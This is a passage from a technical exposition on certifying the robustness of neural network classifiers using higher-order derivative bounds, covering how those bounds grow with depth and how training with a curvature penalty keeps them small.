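At any order, the number of groups in a partition is the order of the activation's derivative in its term, and the size of each group is the order of one derivative of z. There are 15 partitions at order 4 and 115,975 at order 10. Partitions with the same group sizes give the same term, so there are only 5 different terms at order 4 and 42 at order 10.

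### A recursion for every order

Dick and colleagues turn this formula into a bound that moves through the network one layer at a time. Let A_r be the largest size of the activation's r-th derivative, and let κ_ℓ be the spectral norm of W_{ℓ+1}, the matrix that follows the ℓ-th activation layer. For a margin, the last matrix is the single row of weights that computes it. The recursion is

B_q(ℓ) = κ_ℓ · Σ A_{|π|} · Π B_{|v|}(ℓ−1)

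The sum runs over all partitions π of {1, …, q}, |π| is the number of groups, and the product runs over the groups v. At order 3, this is

B₃(ℓ) = κ_ℓ·(A₁B₃ + 3A₂B₁B₂ + A₃B₁³)

where the values on the right come from layer ℓ − 1. The recursion starts with B₁(0) = 1 and all the others at zero, because the first matrix is linear and has no higher derivatives.

Their theorem bounds partial derivatives with respect to individual inputs, including repeated ones, whereas M_k has to cover every direction. We can close this gap by restricting the network to a line. Along x + tu, the network is a function of the single number t, and its first layer computes t·W₁u plus a constant. This is a network with one input whose first matrix is the column W₁u. The length of that column is at most ‖W₁‖, so after D hidden layers

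M_k ≤ B_k(D)·‖W₁‖^k

Working with separate pixels would give a much looser bound. If the columns of W₁ are orthonormal, the line gives a factor of 1 at every order, but adding up the bounds on partial derivatives for a 784-pixel image can give a factor of 28^k at order k, or about 22,000 at order 3. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* bounds the Hessian's derivative one input at a time, and its bound has some of this looseness because its cubic remainder contains the ℓ1 norm of the change as well as the Euclidean norm.

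An earlier version of this recursion, by Keller, Kuo, Nuyens and Sloan, measures each matrix by its largest row sum of absolute weights. For the random layer of 1,024 units in the previous section, the row sum is 32 and the spectral norm is only about 2. However, the Euclidean version bounds the length of an entry-by-entry product by the product of the lengths, which is far too high when a change is spread over many units. If 1,024 units all change at the same rate and the vector of rates has length 1, cubing each entry gives a vector of length 1/1,024, but the Euclidean bound is 1. The largest-entry norm, which is used with row sums, gives an exact bound in this example.

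Entesari and Fazlyab's bound on M₃ uses the same five partitions but treats each unit separately. The term with σ‴ then contains the cube of the length of the unit's weight row, which may be much smaller than the cube of the matrix's spectral norm. They combine the units by adding up absolute weights, which loses any cancellation between positive and negative weights.

### The closed form

The recursion simplifies under the earlier growth condition, A_r ≤ r!·C^(r−1). Let P be the product of all the κ's, and let

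S = 1 + κ₁ + κ₁κ₂ + … + κ₁κ₂⋯κ_{D−1}

The closed form of Dick and colleagues, applied along a line, is

M_k ≤ k!·P·(CS)^(k−1)·‖W₁‖^k

They state it for derivatives in different inputs, but their proof bounds B_q for every q, which is all that the line argument needs.

Order 3 shows why the sum over partitions collapses. Let P and S now stand for the values up to the previous layer, where the closed form gives B₁ = P, B₂ = 2PCS and B₃ = 6PC²S². With A₁ = 1, A₂ = 2C and A₃ = 6C², the bracket in the recursion becomes

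6PC²S² + 12P²C²S + 6P³C² = 6PC²(S + P)²

The new layer therefore replaces S by S + P and multiplies P by the next κ, so the closed form still holds. At higher orders, the partition counts likewise become the coefficients of (S + P)^(k−1).

For tanh, Dick and colleagues prove the growth condition with C = 16/π² ≈ 1.62, but the calculations below use the smaller value 2/π given earlier.

### How much a higher order can gain

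The remainder alone uses up the whole margin at the distance

r = (k!·g/M_k)^(1/k)

The known terms can extend the certificate past this distance only if they raise the margin in every direction. At order 3, the margin would have to bend upwards in every direction at x. Otherwise some direction u has no upward bend, and the slope is zero or negative along either u or −u. For an image with hundreds of pixels, we can therefore usually treat this distance as a ceiling on the order-3 radius. The split-and-bound radius can never exceed this distance.

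Substituting the closed form for M_k turns the ceiling into

r = (g / (P‖W₁‖))^(1/k) · (1 / (CS‖W₁‖))^(1−1/k)

The first factor contains the Lipschitz radius computed from the product of the norms, and the second contains a length that depends only on the weights and the activation. At order 2, the ceiling is the geometric mean of this radius and this length. As k grows, the ceiling approaches 1/(CS‖W₁‖), regardless of the margin. If the Lipschitz radius is larger than this limit, raising the order lowers the ceiling.

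We can try this on the earlier tanh network with two hidden layers and three matrices of norm 2. Here P = 4, S = 3 and ‖W₁‖ = 2, so the limiting length is 0.262. The largest third and fourth derivatives of tanh are 2 and 4.09. For a margin of 2:

| Order | M_k from the recursion | Ceiling | M_k from the closed form | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.250 | 8 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 37 | 0.329 | 61 | 0.256 |
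| 3 | 434 | 0.302 | 700 | 0.258 |
| 4 | 5,680 | 0.303 | 10,700 | 0.259 |

The recursion gives the same L and K as the layer-by-layer calculation in the previous section. Going beyond order 2 does not increase the radius here. With a gradient of length 1, order 2 gives a radius of 0.30, while split-and-bound at order 3 gives at most 0.29, even if the margin has no downward bend at x.

The bounds depend heavily on the activation. The third derivative of softplus never exceeds 0.097, according to *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*. If we replace tanh with softplus and keep the same norms, the recursion gives M₂ = 12, M₃ = 27 and M₄ = 127, with ceilings of 0.58, 0.76 and 0.78. With the same margin and gradient, the order-2 radius is 0.50. If the largest downward curvature at x is 2, the order-3 radius is 0.61.

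When the margin is small, the slope at x limits how much higher orders can enlarge the certified radius, even though the Lipschitz radius is far below the limiting length. With a margin of 0.02, the tanh network has a Lipschitz radius of 0.0025 and an order-2 radius of 0.0155. If m = 5, order 3 gives 0.0187. At a radius of 0.02, the slope term alone would equal the margin, so split-and-bound could add little more at any higher order.

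Loose bounds on the weights are not the only reason for the limit. The one-input margin tanh(x) at x = 2 has no weight matrices to overestimate, and we know its global derivative bounds exactly. Its true distance to the boundary is 2:

| Order | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 1.49 |
| 3 | 1.31 |
| 4 | 1.38 |
| 5 | 1.34 |

As the order grows, the radius approaches π/2 ≈ 1.57 and never reaches 2. This is because tanh, extended to complex numbers, becomes infinite at a distance of π/2 from zero. Its global derivative bounds therefore grow roughly as k!·(2/π)^k, and beyond π/2 the remainder grows with k.

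### Computing the known terms

An order-k certificate needs all the derivatives at x up to order k − 1. For an MNIST image, there are about 300,000 distinct second derivatives, 81 million third derivatives, and about 16 billion fourth derivatives. We would have to recompute these derivatives for each image and each rival class.

At order 3, we can estimate the Hessian's extreme eigenvalues without storing the matrix, by power iteration, which uses automatic differentiation to multiply the Hessian by a vector repeatedly. Entesari and Fazlyab describe this option but found it faster to form the Hessian in their experiments, which had only six inputs. Power iteration also usually approaches an extreme eigenvalue from inside the range of eigenvalues, so it can understate how sharply the function bends downward, which would make the certificate unsound.

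*Trustworthy AI in numerics* (2025) gives an algorithm for bounding a network's derivatives of any order over a box around a point. It was designed for networks that solve differential equations. The algorithm first needs bounds on lower-order derivatives at every layer. It handles one partial derivative at a time, so bounding every third derivative for an image would again take about 81 million calculations.

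Rounding errors are another concern. *HOPE* (2023), which expands trained networks into high-order Taylor polynomials, notes that its error bounds hold only if the computed derivatives are accurate enough. Limited numerical precision sometimes makes them too inaccurate.

### Finding the worst direction

After computing the derivatives, we still have to find the direction in which the Taylor bound falls fastest. At order 2 this is easy, because the gradient gives the direction and the remainder depends only on distance. At order 3, the bound may slope down most steeply in one direction and bend down most sharply in another.

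Suppose the slope at x is 1 along one axis, and the margin bends downwards by 4 only along a perpendicular axis. At a distance of 0.5, split-and-bound allows for a fall of 0.5 from the slope and 0.5 from the bend, or 1 in total. No single direction produces both falls in full, and the largest possible combined fall is 0.625. With g = 2 and M₃ = 6, split-and-bound certifies a radius of 0.70, while minimising over both terms together certifies 0.82.

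Entesari and Fazlyab describe this joint problem as generally intractable. It is easier in the Euclidean norm, however, because the cubic remainder depends only on the length of the change. At a fixed length, we only have to minimise a quadratic over a sphere, a standard problem that we can solve using the eigenvalues of H and a search over one number. Entesari and Fazlyab tried tighter numerical procedures than split-and-bound, but found the gains modest for the extra computation.

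For ℓ∞ changes, the allowed set is a box, and minimising a general quadratic over a box is NP-hard. The closed-form bound for a box multiplies the largest eigenvalue of the scaled Hessian by the number of inputs. The bound is exact only if the direction of greatest curvature points towards a corner of the box.

At order 4 the known terms include a cubic, and minimising a general cubic over a Euclidean ball is also NP-hard. We could bound the cubic term separately, for example by the square root of the sum of its squared coefficients. This gives a sound certificate but loses some of the detail that we computed the third derivatives to obtain.

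### Published uses of order 3

Entesari and Fazlyab's method, HITAB, is a published order-3 bound for networks without added noise. Its formula applies to a classifier's margin, but they tested it on a controller for a simulated quadrotor, with six inputs and two hidden layers of 32 tanh units. The task was to bound the states that the quadrotor could reach. If a bound was not tight enough, a branch-and-bound search split the input region and bounded each part separately. They compared HITAB with a method that uses the gradient and a local curvature bound:

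| Tolerance | Method | Regions examined | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Local order 2 | 908,000 | 320 s |
| 0.01 | HITAB | 119,700 | 109 s |
| 0.001 | Local order 2 | 1,613,000 | 555 s |
| 0.001 | HITAB | 434,800 | 531 s |

At the looser tolerance, HITAB examined about an eighth as many regions and took a third of the time. At the tighter tolerance, it examined about a quarter as many, but the times differed by less than the variation between runs. HITAB took roughly three times as long on each region because it had to compute a Hessian.

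*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* also uses third-order bounds in a branch-and-bound search to prove that learned controllers keep a system stable. Splitting a region makes a loose M₃ less harmful, because halving its width divides the cubic remainder by eight.

This approach does not scale to images. Halving the range of each of six inputs produces 64 regions, but doing the same for 784 pixels produces about 10²³⁶. An image certificate therefore has to cover the whole ball at once, where a loose M₃ weakens it most. As of December 2026, no order-3 radius appears to have been published for an image classifier without smoothing. Higher-order certificates exist for classifiers smoothed with random noise, which a later section covers.

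## Judging whether depth has made the bound useless

Most of the bounds so far multiply one factor per layer, so they depend heavily on depth. We work out how fast each bound grows and compare it with measurements on actual networks to judge whether a huge bound comes from the network itself or only from how we combined its layers.

### Layers that stretch, preserve or shrink

Let β be the spectral norm of the first weight matrix, and suppose that the D matrices after it all have spectral norm κ. The activation has a slope of at most 1 and a second derivative of at most s₂, which is 0.77 for tanh. Multiplying the norms gives

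L = βκ^D

For the curvature bound, we add up the contributions of the hidden layers. The matrices up to hidden layer k can stretch a change in the input by βκ^(k−1), and this factor enters squared. Each of the D + 1 − k matrices after the layer's activation contributes another κ. Layer k therefore adds at most s₂β²κ^(D+k−1), and the total is

K = s₂β²κ^D · (1 + κ + … + κ^(D−1)) = s₂β²κ^D(κ^D − 1)/(κ − 1)

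At κ = 1 the sum in brackets is simply D, so K = s₂β²D. For tanh with β = 1, the formulas give:

| κ | L, D = 2 | L, D = 10 | L, D = 50 | K, D = 2 | K, D = 10 | K, D = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.005 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 7.7 | 38 |
| 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 117 | 2.0 | 32 | 105,000 |
| 2 | 4 | 1,024 | 10¹⁵ | 9.2 | 806,000 | 10³⁰ |

When κ is above 1, each further layer multiplies L by κ and K by roughly κ². When κ equals 1, L stays constant and K grows only linearly with depth. When κ is below 1, both eventually shrink.

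In a real network the matrices have different norms, and their geometric mean replaces κ in the formula for L. For AlexNet, the geometric mean of the eight layer bounds from the first section is 5.5. The activation also shifts the dividing line, because each layer can stretch distances by up to κ times the activation's largest slope. The sigmoid's largest slope is 1/4, so a sigmoid network reaches the dividing line at κ = 4. A GELU network reaches it at about κ = 0.89.

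A norm below 1 shrinks the margin as well as L, so it is not an easy way to get large radii. With κ = 0.9 and 50 hidden layers, L is 0.005. Any two MNIST images are at most 28 apart, so the margin varies by at most 0.14 over all of them. Multiplying the last matrix by 200 would restore margins of a normal size, but it would scale g, b, L and K equally and leave every radius unchanged.

The ratio K/L does not depend on the scale of the last matrix:

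K/L = s₂β(1 + κ + … + κ^(D−1))

For κ below 1, the ratio K/L never exceeds s₂β/(1 − κ), however deep the network is. This ratio also determines which certificate is better. If the slope b at the input is half of L, then by the break-even condition from the second section, curvature gives the larger radius when the Lipschitz radius is below L/K. With β = 1 and tanh, L/K stays above 0.13 at any depth for κ = 0.9. It equals 1.3/D for κ = 1, and for κ = 2 it falls to 0.0013 by ten layers.

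Linear growth is therefore enough to make curvature lose. Take κ = β = 1, a margin of 0.5 and a slope of 0.5 at the input. The Lipschitz radius is 0.5 at every depth:

| Hidden layers | K | Curvature radius | Both bounds combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 1.54 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 2.31 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 7.70 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 77.0 | 0.11 | 0.50 |

The two radii are equal at K = 2, so the curvature radius is smaller than the Lipschitz radius beyond two hidden layers. As the number of hidden layers D grows, the curvature radius eventually shrinks as 1/√D. Combining the bounds adds only about 0.16/D to the Lipschitz radius. The curvature bound remains useful at greater depth for inputs close to the decision boundary. With a margin of 0.05 and the same slope, it gives the larger radius up to 25 hidden layers.

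### The same rate at every order

For κ above 1, K grows about twice as fast as L on a logarithmic scale, so we might expect the curvature radius to collapse sooner. It does not, because the curvature radius depends on the square root of K. One form of the second-order radius is

r = 2g / (b + √(b² + 2Kg))

For a fixed margin, √(2Kg) grows as κ^D. The slope b can't exceed L, so it grows no faster than κ^D. The denominator therefore grows as κ^D, and the curvature radius shrinks as κ^(−D), just like the Lipschitz radius g/L. With κ = 2, ten more layers divide both radii by about 1,000.

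Depth then has little influence on which radius is larger. If b is small compared with L, the ratio of the curvature radius to the Lipschitz radius in a deep network approaches

√(2(κ − 1) / (s₂g))

For tanh with a margin of 2, this ratio is 1.14 at κ = 2 and 0.36 at κ = 1.1. The curvature certificate does relatively better when κ is large, but neither certificate proves much then.

This argument relies on the margin staying fixed as the depth grows, which is reasonable for tanh. The outputs of the last hidden layer lie between −1 and 1, so with n units the margin can vary by at most 2κ√n, whatever the depth. A softplus network has no such limit. If its margin grows in proportion to κ^D, the Lipschitz radius stays constant while the curvature radius shrinks as κ^(−D/2).

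Higher derivatives don't escape the growth. The ceiling on the order-k radius in the previous section combines two lengths, the first raised to the power 1/k and the second to the power 1 − 1/k. With equal norms, they are

g/(βκ^D) and (κ − 1)/(Cβ(κ^D − 1))

Both shrink as κ^(−D), and their exponents in the ceiling add up to 1, so the ceiling also shrinks as κ^(−D) for every k. A higher order can change the constant in front but not the rate.

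### A network that really is that steep

A chain with one tanh neuron in each hidden layer shows that this rate can be correct. Let the first weight be 1, let all later weights be 2, and leave out the offsets:

g(x) = 2·tanh(2·tanh(… 2·tanh(x)))

The boundary is at x = 0. Every neuron receives 0 there, and tanh has slope 1 at 0, so the slope of the whole chain is exactly 2^D. The product of the norms is therefore the true Lipschitz constant.

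At each depth, we take the input at which the margin equals 1. We can find it by inverting the chain one neuron at a time, which also gives its true distance to the boundary:

| Hidden layers | Lipschitz radius | Curvature radius | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.525 | 0.549 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.254 | 0.282 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.123 | 0.142 |
| 5 | 0.0313 | 0.0302 | 0.0355 |
| 10 | 0.00098 | 0.00094 | 0.00111 |

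The true distance also halves with each layer, and the Lipschitz radius is always at least 87% of it. At ten layers, a change of 0.0012 alters the predicted class. A better bound could hardly increase the radius, and a much larger radius would require a different network.

The same ten-layer chain has other inputs for which the bound is useless. At x = 0.5 the margin has levelled off at 1.915, so the Lipschitz radius is 1.915/1,024 ≈ 0.0019 and the curvature radius is 0.0022. The true distance is 0.5, more than 200 times as large as either. Both global constants are exact or nearly exact, but they describe the region around zero, which is far from x = 0.5.

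The derivative of a wide network reaches the product of its weight matrices' norms only if each matrix stretches most in the direction of the change coming from the previous layer and the units involved are near the steepest part of their activation. A chain of single neurons has only one direction at each layer, so the alignment is automatic.

### Measurements on trained networks

Singla and Feizi measured how far trained networks are from this worst case. They adversarially trained MNIST networks with 1,024 units per layer, using their own attack and no curvature penalty. For each pair of a true class and a runner-up class, they computed the largest Hessian eigenvalue at any test image of that pair. They averaged these maxima over all pairs with at least 100 images and compared the result with the average of their curvature bound. Their layer counts include the output layer, so a two-layer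 network has D = 1.

| Activation | Layers | Largest curvature found | Curvature bound | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 2 | 7.2 | 72 | 10 |
| Sigmoid | 3 | 19 | 3,295 | 171 |
| Sigmoid | 4 | 87 | 343,582 | 3,949 |
| tanh | 2 | 12.8 | 108 | 8 |
| tanh | 3 | 134 | 17,768 | 133 |
| tanh | 4 | 914 | 37,148,156 | 40,657 |

The curvature found is only a lower estimate of the true maximum, because the Hessian could be larger between the test images. Singla and Feizi call it a "rough estimate". The bound therefore overestimates the true maximum by at most these ratios. A plot in the same paper shows a ratio of about 15,418 for a four-layer sigmoid network, perhaps from a different training run.

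Even so, the bound grew far more with depth than the curvature found at the test images. From two to four layers, the sigmoid bound rose by a factor of almost 5,000, but the curvature rose only 12-fold. For tanh, the factors were about 345,000 and 71.

The growth formula gives a rough estimate of each layer's factor. For the sigmoid bound to rise from 72 to 3,295, a layer has to stretch by a factor of about 6, and the next step requires a factor of about 10. These factors include the path totals in Singla and Feizi's bound, which add up absolute weights and can grow much faster than the norms. The networks were also trained separately, so their weights differ.

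We can convert both columns into the margin that a certificate would need. By the closed form, a radius of 0.5 requires a margin of at least ½K × 0.5² = K/8, even if the slope at the input is zero. For the four-layer sigmoid network, the bound gives a required margin of about 43,000. A classifier usually turns a margin g into odds of e^g to 1 between the two classes, so no realistic margin is that large. The curvature found for the same network requires a margin of only 10.9, or odds of about 54,000 to 1, which a confident classifier can reach. For the four-layer tanh network, the curvature found would still require a margin of 114, so even a perfect global curvature bound would be of little use.

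The accuracies on these networks fit this picture. The table gives the share of test images that survived PGD with changes of size 0.5 and the share that the curvature certificate covered at that size:

| Activation | Layers | Correct under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 2 | 96.17% | 95.04% |
| Sigmoid | 3 | 90.26% | 0% |
| Sigmoid | 4 | 83.04% | 0% |
| tanh | 2 | 95.48% | 92.69% |
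| tanh | 3 | 86.38% | 0% |
| tanh | 4 | 75.18% | 0% |

The attack succeeded more often on the deeper networks, so part of the loss in certified accuracy reflects a real loss of robustness. But accuracy under attack fell only from 96% to 90%, which cannot explain why certified accuracy fell from 95% to zero. Training against a stronger attack, PGD, did not fix the certificate. A four-layer sigmoid network trained this way kept 96.26% accuracy under attack, yet the curvature certificate covered none of its test images at a radius of 0.5, and the mean certified radius was 0.0066.

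Singla and Feizi also trained standard networks, with neither adversarial examples nor a penalty. They report the mean radius against the runner-up class over 150 correctly classified images:

| Dataset and activation | Layers | Curvature radius | CROWN radius | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, sigmoid | 2 | 0.485 | 0.284 | 76.3% |
| MNIST, sigmoid | 3 | 0.069 | 0.246 | 85.2% |
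| MNIST, sigmoid | 4 | 0.0045 | 0.195 | 83.3% |
| MNIST, tanh | 2 | 0.400 | 0.239 | 79.1% |
| MNIST, tanh | 3 | 0.012 | 0.082 | 77.4% |
| MNIST, tanh | 4 | 0.0003 | 0.036 | 69.2% |
| CIFAR-10, sigmoid | 2 | 0.382 | 0.372 | 37.8% |
| CIFAR-10, sigmoid | 3 | 0.014 | 0.191 | 34.8% |
| CIFAR-10, sigmoid | 4 | 0.0019 | 0.193 | 34.4% |

On MNIST, the deeper sigmoid networks withstood the attack better than the two-layer network, although their curvature radius was up to 107 times smaller. Their CROWN radius, which is computed from the range of inputs each unit can receive near the image, shrank by only a third. The evidence is less clear for the tanh networks, because their CROWN radius fell almost sevenfold and the attack became more effective, so the boundary may also have moved closer. The CIFAR-10 networks classified only 46% to 49% of the unaltered images correctly, which explains their low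 accuracy under attack.

In all three groups, curvature gave the larger radius for networks with two layers and the smaller one for those with three and four. Some of this decline arises because Singla and Feizi report the distance their search travels instead of the full bound. For a given slope, that distance shrinks as 1/K, while the closed form shrinks as 1/√K. The reported radii can therefore fall with depth at up to twice the exponential rate that the equal-rate argument gives.

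### Slowing the growth

Expanding the whole network, as the layerwise algorithm does, lowers the Lipschitz bound but does not stop it from growing. For two layers, the expansion saves at most a quarter. We can extend this best case to any depth by supposing that the product of any two neighbouring matrices is zero. If ℓ_k is the bound for k layers divided by the product of their norms, the expansion reduces to

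ℓ_k = ½ℓ_{k−1} + ¼ℓ_{k−2}

Starting from ℓ₀ = ℓ₁ = 1, this gives 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5, and the ratio of successive terms approaches 0.81. At best, each layer therefore multiplies the bound by 0.81κ instead of κ, so the bound still grows exponentially with depth if κ is above 1.24.

Anchoring can do more, because it uses the input being certified. For Lipschitz constants, every factor can depend on the input:

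L_h(x) ≤ L_f(g(x)) · L_g(x)

where h again applies g first and then f. In the ten-layer chain at x = 0.5, multiplying the anchored constants of the neurons and their weights gives about 16, compared with a global constant of 1,024. The certified radius rises from 0.0019 to 0.12, about a quarter of the true distance. The later neurons all receive a value near 1.9, where the anchored constant of tanh is 0.60, so each further layer multiplies the bound by 1.2 instead of 2. For the growth to stop altogether at κ = 2, the anchored constants would have to fall to 0.5, which happens when the units receive values of about 2.5 or more in size.

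Anchoring removes only part of the growth in the curvature bound, because the Lipschitz constant of the later layers stays global. Even if the earlier layers no longer stretched the input at all, the contribution of the first hidden layer would still contain κ^D. K would then grow as κ^D instead of κ^(2D), and the curvature radius would shrink as κ^(−D/2) instead of κ^(−D). With κ = 2, ten layers would shrink the radius by a factor of 32 instead of about 1,000.

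Anchoring reduced the curvature bounds on Entesari and colleagues' MNIST networks, but they still listed tighter bounds for even deeper networks as a goal for future work.

### Wide networks with random weights

The alignment that makes the chain so steep is unlikely when the weights are random. Dick and colleagues proved a version of this for tanh networks at Xavier initialisation, a common way of drawing the starting weights in which every entry of a hidden n × n matrix comes from a normal distribution with variance 1/n.

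Such a matrix has a spectral norm of about 2, so the deterministic bound doubles with each layer. But a unit vector chosen independently of the matrix keeps almost the same length, because each of the n entries of the product has variance 1/n and their squares add up to about 1. The matrix nearly doubles the length of vectors only in certain directions, which depend on its entries. The earlier layers determine the direction that arrives, and their weights are independent of those entries.

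More precisely, the probability that a hidden matrix stretches a given direction by more than 1 + 1/(2D) is at most e^(−n/(8D²)). For n = 1,024 and three hidden layers, that is less than one in a million. A Lipschitz bound has to hold for every input, so Dick and colleagues choose a finite set of representative directions such that every possible incoming direction is close to one of them. If the network is wide enough, with high probability each hidden matrix stretches every representative by at most 1 + 1/(2D), and therefore every incoming direction by at most 1 + 1/D. Over D layers, these factors multiply to less than e ≈ 2.72.

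The proof treats very short derivative vectors separately, because a small change in the input can completely change their direction. It applies the full spectral norm to them, but they are so short that each layer adds only a term of order 1/D.

For higher derivatives, the proof splits the sum over partitions from the previous section. The partition with a single group carries the highest derivative from one layer to the next, and it causes the exponential growth in the deterministic bound. Here it gains a factor of only 1 + 1/D per layer. The other partitions involve lower derivatives, and Dick and colleagues bound them with the full spectral norm. At order 2, they add a roughly constant amount at each layer, so the total grows linearly with depth. The network therefore behaves much as if κ were 1. At order k, the result is

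|derivative of order k| ≤ C₀ · k! · (C₁D)^(k−1) · (product of k input factors)

with constants C₀ and C₁ that do not depend on the depth. Each input factor bounds the length of one column of the first matrix and is at most 3. For k = 1, the depth disappears from the bound altogether.

The theorem holds with probability at least 1 − η if the network has at least two hidden layers and their width n satisfies

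n ≥ C · (D³n₀²(1 + ln n₀) + D²(1 + ln(D/η)))

where n₀ is the number of inputs. For an MNIST image, n₀ = 784 and n₀²(1 + ln n₀) is about 4.7 million. Dick and colleagues do not give a value for C. With C = 1, two hidden layers would each need about 38 million units, and ten would each need 4.7 billion. Conversely, two hidden layers of 1,024 units would meet the condition for at most six inputs with a failure probability of 1%.

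A bound that doesn't grow with depth can still be useless. The theorem implies a Euclidean Lipschitz constant of at most 3C₀√n₀. The values chosen in the proof give C₀ ≈ 323, so the bound for 784 inputs is about 27,000. A margin of 10 would then certify a radius of 0.0004. The proof is meant to give the right dependence on depth, not small constants, so the true Lipschitz constant may be far lower.

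The theorem is also incomplete for a curvature certificate, because it covers only mixed derivatives in which each input appears at most once. At order 2, these are the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian. K also has to account for the diagonal entries, which are second derivatives in a single pixel.

Most importantly, the theorem describes the network before training. Training adjusts every matrix in response to what the other layers compute, so the matrices are no longer independent, and the argument that they are unlikely to align no longer applies. Dick and colleagues point out that the bound may not hold after unrestricted training. To extend it, they would need limits on the weights or a proof that training keeps the network in a region where the bound still holds.

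Results for ReLU networks show a similar contrast between the norm product and typical random weights. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, study a variant of He initialisation, which doubles the variance of the hidden weights because ReLU removes about half of the signal. Without offsets, they prove that the Euclidean Lipschitz constant is, with high probability, within a constant factor of

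√(n₀ · ln(eD))

This expression is 1.8 times as large with ten hidden layers as with one, and 2.4 times as large with 100. The upper and lower bounds match, so the maximum gradient length over all inputs does grow this slowly. At any fixed input, the gradient's length is about √n₀ regardless of depth, and the logarithm appears only when we take the maximum over all inputs.

The upper bound is weaker with random offsets. For offsets drawn from a fixed symmetric distribution, such as the normal distribution, it is proportional to √n₀·(√D + √ln n), while the lower bound stays the same. Far from the origin, the network resembles one without offsets, but the distance at which this begins contains a factor of 3^D, and handling the inputs closer in adds the √D term. The bound is still a large improvement on an earlier one by some of the same researchers, which grew exponentially with depth.

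The matching bounds for ReLU networks without offsets require a width of at least a constant times n₀D⁶ln(eD). If we set the constant to 1, two hidden layers need about 85,000 units each for MNIST, compared with 38 million in the tanh theorem. The ReLU requirement grows faster with depth and exceeds the tanh requirement beyond about 12 layers.

The Lipschitz constants are harder to compare. Dirksen and colleagues use much larger output weights than the tanh theorem and consider all possible inputs, while the tanh theorem covers only inputs between 0 and 1 and gives no lower bound. The ReLU result also doesn't cover curvature, since a ReLU network has no finite curvature bound K.

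Dirksen and colleagues describe one recent result that applies beyond initialisation. It covers networks with smooth activations in the lazy regime, where training barely changes the weights, but its upper bound grows exponentially with depth. They leave the corresponding question for trained ReLU networks to future work.

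## Training networks whose derivative bounds stay small

Ordinary training does not keep derivative bounds small, and for networks with more than two layers the bounds are usually too large to give a useful certificate. We can keep them small by adding the bound to the training loss, or by building the network from layers that never increase the distance between two inputs.

### Penalising the curvature bound

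Singla and Feizi train a network to minimise

ℓ + γK

where ℓ is the cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, and K is their curvature bound for the margin between the correct class and the runner-up. The weight γ sets the price of curvature. K depends on the weights and the two classes but not on the image, so lowering it limits how sharply the margin can bend everywhere, including at inputs that never occur in training.

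Gradient descent needs the gradient of K with respect to the weights. Most of the formula for K consists of sums and products, which standard software differentiates automatically, but Singla and Feizi had to add the gradient of the spectral norm themselves. Let v be the unit vector that W stretches most, and let u be the unit vector in the direction of Wv, so that Wv = ‖W‖u. Then

∇‖W‖ = uvᵀ

A small change ΔW changes the length of Wv by uᵀ(ΔW)v. The vector v shifts too, but this has no first-order effect because v maximises the length. The gradient is therefore uvᵀ. For a diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 0.5, uvᵀ has a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, so a gradient descent step of size 0.1 lowers the 3 to 2.9 and leaves the 0.5 unchanged. Power iteration finds u and v. Since the weights barely change in one training step, a single iteration from the previous step's vectors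 is enough to update them.

Training could lower K without making the network any more robust, because shrinking the last weight matrix lowers K but leaves every certified radius unchanged. The cross-entropy works against this because it is larger for small margins. If every training input had the same margin g over a single rival, shrinking the last matrix would stop paying off when

g/(1 + e^g) = γK

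With γ = 0.01 and K = 10, a margin of about 3.5 satisfies this condition. Training can then only reduce the loss further by lowering K relative to the margin, which does increase the radius.

Singla and Feizi combine the penalty with adversarial training, replacing each training image with the worst nearby image that their search finds. They call the combination Curvature-based Robust Training, or CRT. These are their MNIST results for networks with four layers, counting the output layer, and 1,024 units per layer:

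| γ | Sigmoid: accuracy | Sigmoid: bound K | Sigmoid: certified at 0.5 | Softplus: accuracy | Softplus: certified at 1.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.22% | 343,582 | 0% | – | – |
| 0.01 | 97.83% | 10.2 | 93.41% | 97.80% | 6.25% |
| 0.03 | 97.07% | 5.0 | 92.65% | 97.09% | 29.64% |
| 0.05 | 96.38% | 3.4 | 91.33% | 96.33% | 44.44% |
| 0.07 | 96.08% | 2.7 | 90.67% | 95.60% | 53.19% |

At γ = 0.01, the penalty makes the sigmoid network's bound about 34,000 times smaller and lowers its accuracy by only 0.4 points. Dividing all four matrices by the same factor c shrinks the terms of K by c⁵ to c⁷, so a factor between 4.4 and 8 is enough for this reduction. The largest curvature found at test images fell from 87 to 1.7, so the network itself became flatter. The bound also became tighter, falling from about 3,900 times the largest curvature found to 6 times.

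The best γ depends on the radius we want to certify. At radius r, the curvature certificate subtracts ½Kr² from the margin, which is 0.125K at a radius of 0.5 and 1.25K at 1.58. At 0.5, γ = 0.01 already makes K small enough, and a heavier penalty only lowers accuracy, but at 1.58 the certified accuracy was still rising at the heaviest penalty in the table.

Singla and Feizi's table of exact certificates lists an accuracy of 95.24% for the sigmoid network at γ = 0.07. They report the same accuracy for the tanh network, so the 96.08% above is probably the correct figure for the sigmoid network. In that case, the penalty lowers accuracy by about two points instead of three.

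The penalty also works without adversarial training. With γ = 0.01, the four-layer sigmoid network's accuracy fell from 98.39% to 97.41%, while its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from zero to 89.61%. This is higher than the 83.3% accuracy of the unpenalised network under an attack of that size, so the penalty seems to have made the network more robust as well as easier to certify, although the certificates cover only the runner-up class. The average CROWN radius, which doesn't use the curvature bound, also roughly doubled, from 0.195 to 0.406.

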